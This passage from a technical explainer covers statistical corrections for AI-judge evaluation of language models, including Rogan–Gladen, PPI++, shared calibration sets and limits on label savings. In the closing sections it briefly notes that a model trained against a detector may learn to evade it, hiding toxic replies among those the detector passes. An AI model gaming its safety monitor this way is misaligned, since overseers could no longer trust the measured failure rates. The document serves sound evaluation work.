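An evaluator should therefore prefer a held-out detector that works differently, and confirm that it is accurate on outputs from the optimised model. The developer must also avoid optimising against it, which includes releasing whichever version of a model gets the best held-out score.

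### What developers should disclose

An evaluator can't tell which kind of comparison applies without knowing how each model was developed. Li and colleagues point out that most language models' training data is not public, and they found few documented cases of one model learning from another. At a minimum, a developer who publishes a detector's results should state:

- which detectors, including versions, prompts and thresholds, it used to filter data, choose answers, reward the model or decide which version to release;
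- which AI models wrote, rewrote or labelled the training data, and whether any of them is related to the judge;
- how strong the optimisation was, for example the number of training steps, the number of candidates per prompt and the distance from the starting model;
- which detectors it held out, and how often it looked at their scores before the final test.

The developer should also publish or keep outputs from before and after the training, so that others can score both with their own detector. Without this information, an outside evaluator has no grounds for assuming that a model was not optimised for the judge, especially if many developers train on that judge's answers.

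## Correcting the comparison with human labels

If people label some of the outputs, an evaluator can estimate how often the detector is wrong and use that estimate to correct the flagged rates. The outputs that both people and the detector have labelled form a *calibration set*. When the evaluator is comparing models, it matters a great deal which model wrote the outputs in this set.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

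The flagged rate equals the false-positive rate plus J times the true rate. Solving for the true rate gives

> true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / J

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. For the toxicity detector, which has a false-positive rate of 10% and a J of 0.7, the correction turns A's flagged rate of 17% into (17 − 10) / 0.7 = 10%, and B's 14.2% into 6%. It recovers both the gap and the ratio between the models' true rates, so claims such as "halved" become meaningful.

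In practice the evaluator has to estimate the error rates, and dividing by J magnifies any mistake in them. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate:

> [ f(1 − f)/n + (1 − t)² × p(1 − p)/m₀ + t² × s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / J²

Here f is the flagged rate, t the true rate, p the false-positive rate and s the sensitivity. The detector alone labels n outputs, and the calibration set contains m₀ harmless outputs and m₁ toxic ones.

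Suppose people label 1,000 of A's replies and find 100 toxic, while the detector labels an unlimited number of others. The corrected rate has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. The human labels alone would give a standard error of 0.95 points, so the corrected estimate is less precise.

Current judges are often too inaccurate for the correction to beat plain counting. Even when the true rate is 50%, the most favourable case, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 85% on both before the correction can do better. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena votes and none was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier task for judges, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

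The correction is more attractive when the evaluator can reuse the calibration set. Lee and colleagues show that it stays valid when the tested outputs have a different true rate from the calibration set, provided that the detector's sensitivity and false-positive rate are the same on both. An evaluator could therefore label one model's outputs and apply the same correction to every later model without labelling more outputs. But this assumes that the detector's error rates are constant across models, which was already in doubt.

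### One calibration set for two models

Suppose the evaluator measures the detector's error rates on B's replies and uses them for both models, but the detector's sensitivity is 80% on B's replies and 50% on A's.

| | True rate | Flagged rate | Corrected with B's error rates | Corrected with each model's own error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 14.0% | 5.7% | 10% |
| Model B | 6% | 14.2% | 6.0% | 6% |

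The shared correction ranks A as less toxic than B, as the flagged rates do, because it subtracts the same false-positive rate from both flagged rates and divides both results by the same J. The subtraction cancels out, so the corrected gap is the flagged gap divided by J. A shared correction with a positive J therefore can't fix a wrong ranking, and it widens the gap whether the gap is real or spurious.

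Fiedler derives how far the shared correction misses. In the terms used here, the error in A's corrected rate is

> [ true rate of A × (sensitivity on A − sensitivity on B)
> + (1 − true rate of A) × (false-positive rate on A − false-positive rate on B) ] / J on B

In the example, this is 0.1 × (−30) / 0.7, or −4.3 points, which takes A from 10% to 5.7%. If J were 0.2, the same difference in sensitivity would produce an error of 15 points.

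### Prediction-powered inference

Another approach starts from the human labels and uses the detector only to adjust for luck in which outputs people happened to label. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, refined an earlier method called prediction-powered inference, or PPI. For yes-or-no labels, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write the refined version as

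> estimate = human-labelled rate + λ × (flagged rate on unlabelled outputs − flagged rate on labelled outputs)

Suppose people label 500 of A's replies and find 60 toxic, or 12%. The detector flags 92 of the same 500, or 18.4%, but only 17.0% of a much larger batch of A's other replies. The labelled sample therefore probably has a higher share of toxic replies than A usually produces, so 12% is probably too high. With a weight λ of 0.45, the estimate becomes 12 + 0.45 × (17.0 − 18.4), or 11.4%, which is closer to the true 10%.

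The weight λ sets how far the detector can move the estimate. Zero means human labels only, and 1 gives the original PPI. When the unlabelled batch is very large, the best weight is

> λ = J × true rate × (1 − true rate) / [flagged rate × (1 − flagged rate)]

For A, this is 0.45. With a useless detector, J and the weight are both zero, so the estimate uses only the human labels. The Rogan–Gladen correction would instead divide by a number close to zero.

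Chen and colleagues' variance formulas show how much the choice of method matters for A, given 1,000 randomly chosen labelled replies and an unlimited number of unlabelled ones:

| Method | Standard error | Labels needed for the same precision without a detector |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.95 points | 1,000 |
| Rogan–Gladen with A's own labels | 1.41 points | 450 |
| Original PPI (λ = 1) | 1.03 points | 860 |
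| PPI++ (λ = 0.45) | 0.79 points | 1,450 |

With PPI++, telling A from B would take about 520 human labels per model, instead of the 720 calculated earlier for a perfect detector.

PPI++ needs human labels on each model's outputs because the labelled and unlabelled outputs have to come from the same source. If both are random samples of A's replies, the detector's expected flagged rate is the same on both, so the difference in brackets averages zero whatever the detector's error rates. PPI++ therefore does not need constant error. In the example where sensitivity on A is only 50%, the estimate would still centre on 10%, though the detector would save fewer labels.

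If the evaluator estimated A's rate from B's labels, the term in brackets would also include the real difference between the models. Fiedler shows that the weight would then have to be 1/J, which turns PPI++ back into the Rogan–Gladen correction. With B's labelled rate of 6%, the estimate for A would be 6 + (17.0 − 14.2) / 0.7 = 10% if the detector had the same error rates on both models, but 5.7% if its sensitivity on A were 50%.

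The labelled outputs must also be a random sample. Lee and colleagues simulated a model with a true accuracy of 50% and calibration sets with accuracies from 25% to 75%. With the judge's error rates held constant, the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased, but the original PPI estimate did not. A calibration set assembled from suspected failures is therefore unsuitable for PPI++.

### Fiedler's comparison of the methods

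Fiedler first compared the methods in simulations of two models whose true accuracies differed by 5 percentage points. When J differed by 0.05 between the models, the 95% intervals from the shared correction contained the true gap less than 95% of the time, even at moderate values of J. In a second set of simulations, J was 0.3 for one model and up to 0.3 higher for the other. At the largest difference, the shared correction gave an estimate further from the truth than the uncorrected verdicts did. The PPI++ intervals still contained the true gap close to 95% of the time when J fell, and the PPI++ estimates changed comparatively little as the difference in J grew.

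Fiedler then used real answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to MMLU-Pro questions. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct option. Fiedler used the benchmark's answer key in place of human labels, with a random third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing.

The shared correction used only the human labels for Qwen, as if Qwen were an established model and Gemma 3 a new one. One version of PPI++ used the same total number of labels as the shared correction, split between the two models, and another used twice as many. The table gives Gemma 3's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals, when Gemma 4 was the judge.

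| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected verdicts | −3.8 (−7.0 to −0.7) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared labels | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | −0.8 (−8.6 to +7.2) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, same total as shared | −0.8 (−8.3 to +6.0) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |
| PPI++, twice the labels | −0.4 (−4.4 to +3.7) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) |

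In biology, the judge accepted 97.5% of Qwen's right answers but 74.6% of Gemma 3's. J was 0.53 for Qwen and 0.18 for Gemma 3. The uncorrected verdicts put the weaker model well ahead, and the shared correction nearly doubled this false lead by dividing it by Qwen's J (−11.5 / 0.53). Correcting each model with its own error rates no longer gave a confident wrong result, but the interval was almost 100 points wide because Gemma 3's J was so small.

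PPI++ was the only method that put Gemma 3 ahead, but it overstated the lead, and with twice the labels its interval excluded the true value. When Mistral was the judge, PPI++ overstated the lead by about as much. PPI++ relies mostly on the human labels when J is low, and both judges used the same labelled questions, so Gemma 3 probably happened to do unusually well on the labelled third of the questions. A different random split might not have shown the problem.

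Gemma 3 and Qwen were nearly tied on mathematics, and the judge was reasonably good, with a J of 0.64 for Gemma 3 and 0.67 for Qwen. The uncorrected verdicts and the shared correction still gave Qwen a statistically significant lead. With Mistral as judge, the shared correction put Qwen 8.9 points ahead. This correction underestimated Gemma 3's accuracy by 7.3 points, and the formula for a mismatched calibration set accounts for 5.4 of those points.

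Fiedler also tested law questions, where the uncorrected comparison was right by luck. Mistral scored the two models at 72% and 70%, although their true accuracies were 33% and 31%. The measured gap was 2.5 points and the true gap was 2.6. J was below 0.2 for both models, so constant error alone would have shrunk the gap to about half a point, but differential error happened to add about two points.

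### Two diagnostics

Fiedler proposes that evaluators report J for each model and the difference in J between the models, each with a confidence interval. A low J means even a corrected estimate may be unstable. A difference clearly away from zero means the models should not share a calibration set. In biology, with Gemma 4 as judge, the difference was −0.35, with an interval from −0.51 to −0.19, which would have clearly warned an evaluator against using a shared set.

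A difference near zero is much less informative. In mathematics it was −0.03, with an interval from −0.14 to 0.08, and the shared correction still failed. Two systems can also have the same J when differences in their error rates offset each other, as in the opening section's example of two equally compliant systems, where J was 0.6 for both. Correcting the second system's flagged rate of 60% with the first one's false-positive rate of 16% would give (60 − 16) / 0.6, or 73%, when the true rate is 50%.

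Comparing sensitivity and the false-positive rate separately is therefore better, and Fiedler recommends reporting both. When Mistral judged mathematics answers, the interval for the difference in J included zero, but the share of right answers it accepted was 6.0 percentage points lower for Gemma 3 than for Qwen (interval 2.1 to 9.9 points).

All these checks need human labels for outputs from both models, which removes much of the saving from sharing a calibration set. An evaluator who has those labels can use them directly in PPI++. Sharing can still save labels later if the evaluator repeatedly tests the same models with the same judge and has good evidence that the judge's error rates are stable.

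### Assuming only limits on the errors

An evaluator without enough labels for a precise estimate may still be confident that the error rates lie within certain limits. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, show what follows from a minimum sensitivity and a minimum specificity:

> (flagged rate + minimum specificity − 1) / minimum specificity ≤ true rate ≤ flagged rate / minimum sensitivity

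Both limits must stay between 0% and 100%. If the toxicity detector's sensitivity is at least 70% and its specificity at least 88% on every model, A's true rate lies between 5.7% and 24.3%, and B's between 2.5% and 20.3%. The ranges overlap, so these assumptions don't determine which model has the higher true rate. A model with a true rate of 40% would have a flagged rate of 38% and a range from 29.5% to 54.3%, entirely above B's.

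For yes-or-no labels, no method can narrow these ranges without further assumptions. Adding upper limits narrows them. If sensitivity is between 70% and 90% and the false-positive rate is between 8% and 12%, B's range shrinks to 2.8–10.0%. That is low enough to distinguish B from a model with a true rate of 20%, but not from A.

With no limits on the detector's errors, the flagged rate is compatible with any true rate from 0% to 100%. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer prove that adding more judges or prompts doesn't change this. They prove the same for assuming that the detector flags toxic outputs at least as often as harmless ones, because a detector whose flags are unrelated to toxicity meets that assumption. High overall agreement with people also restricts the comparison only weakly, because misses and false alarms can offset each other differently for each model. Even 95% agreement on every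 model would guarantee the right order only when the models' true rates differ by more than 10 points.

Other methods combine human labels with limits on the judge's error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the true rate and the judge's error rates together, restricting the error rates to a range calculated from the labelled data. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe replies, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. Grouping the outputs by the judge's confidence and setting separate ranges for each group reduced the error by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarce.

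If the assumed error rates are wrong, the corrected estimate stays biased however much data the evaluator collects. As with raw flagged rates, the false-positive rate matters most when failures are rare. Under Shen and colleagues' formula, when the true failure rate is 10%, a small error in the assumed false-positive rate biases the estimate nine times as much as an equal error in the assumed sensitivity.

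*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether a model's failure rate is below a fixed limit. Suppose B's has to be below 10%. A true rate of 10% corresponds to a flagged rate of 17%, and the test subtracts a margin from that for random error, including error in the estimated sensitivity and false-positive rate. With 1,000 human labels on B's replies and 10,000 more labels from the detector, B would pass if its flagged rate were below about 15.2%, which it is. The paper acknowledges that PPI methods are more likely to pass a model whose true failure rate is below the limit, but its test also shows how accurate the detector is.

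Katoch and colleagues estimate known biases, such as a preference for longer answers, from the judge's own verdicts, without human labels. Their method can correct only the biases that someone thought to include.

### How many labels a detector can save

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed to evaluate a model if the judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the model succeeds.

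The proof has two steps. Among all unbiased methods, PPI++ with the best weight has the lowest variance. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, it makes each human label worth at most

> 1 / (1 − r²)

labels, where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Dorner and colleagues then show that r² cannot exceed one half under the stated condition.

High agreement is weak evidence that a judge is useful when the model nearly always succeeds. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a judge that accepted every answer would agree with the truth 90% of the time but provide no information. A judge that is right about 90% of the correct answers and 90% of the wrong ones has the same agreement and is useful, but its r² is only 0.39, so it saves 39% of the labels.

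The limit also applies to the toxicity detector, which classifies 89% of A's replies correctly. Because 90% of A's replies are harmless, the detector can't save more than half of the labels, and it actually saves 31%. If a model failed only 2% of the time, a detector would have to be right more than 98% of the time to save more than half.

In experiments, the savings were usually smaller than the limit. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the best possible method more than doubled the value of human labels only when strong judges graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 as the judge came close to doubling it for some models but never did. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped somewhat, but not enough to exceed the limit for the strongest models. These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. Both judges and the models they grade have improved since,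 and whether the limit applies depends on which of the two makes fewer mistakes.

Larger savings are possible when judging is much easier than doing the task. For example, if the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model, the value of each label can rise at most eightfold, rather than twofold. Methods that make assumptions about the detector's errors can also save more, because the theorem covers only methods that are unbiased whatever those errors are. Sharing a calibration set requires no labels for the second model's outputs, but only because it assumes constant error.

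The theorem applies to people too. If crowdworkers often disagree with experts, their labels need the same kind of correction as an AI judge's.

### Fresh labels after optimisation

Human labels collected before a model was trained against the detector describe outputs that the model may no longer write. In the earlier example, training cut A's flagged rate from 17% to 11%, and the true rate afterwards could have been 1.4%, 8% or 10%, depending on how the detector's error rates had changed. In all three cases, the Rogan–Gladen correction with the old error rates gives 1.4%, and PPI++ with the old labels gives 10 + 0.45 × (11 − 17), or 7.3%.

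Neither method can detect the change, because the old labels contain no information about it. Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that labelled and unlabelled outputs come from the same distribution, and training breaks that assumption. Fiedler warns that neither J nor the difference in J between models would reveal such a mismatch, since the evaluator calculates both from the calibration set.

The evaluator therefore needs human labels on a random sample of A's *later* outputs. Among 500 new replies, people would find about 7 toxic ones if the true rate had fallen to 1.4%, 40 if it were 8% and 50 if it were still 10%. This sample would easily distinguish a real fall to 1.4% from the other two cases. Showing that A at 8% is worse than B at 6% would take about 2,550 labels per model using human labels alone.

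The sample has to include replies that the detector passed, because if A has learned to evade the detector, most of its toxic replies will be among them. Further training can change the error rates again, so each new version of the model needs its own labels. As with a held-out detector, the developer should not use those labels to train the model or to choose which version to release.
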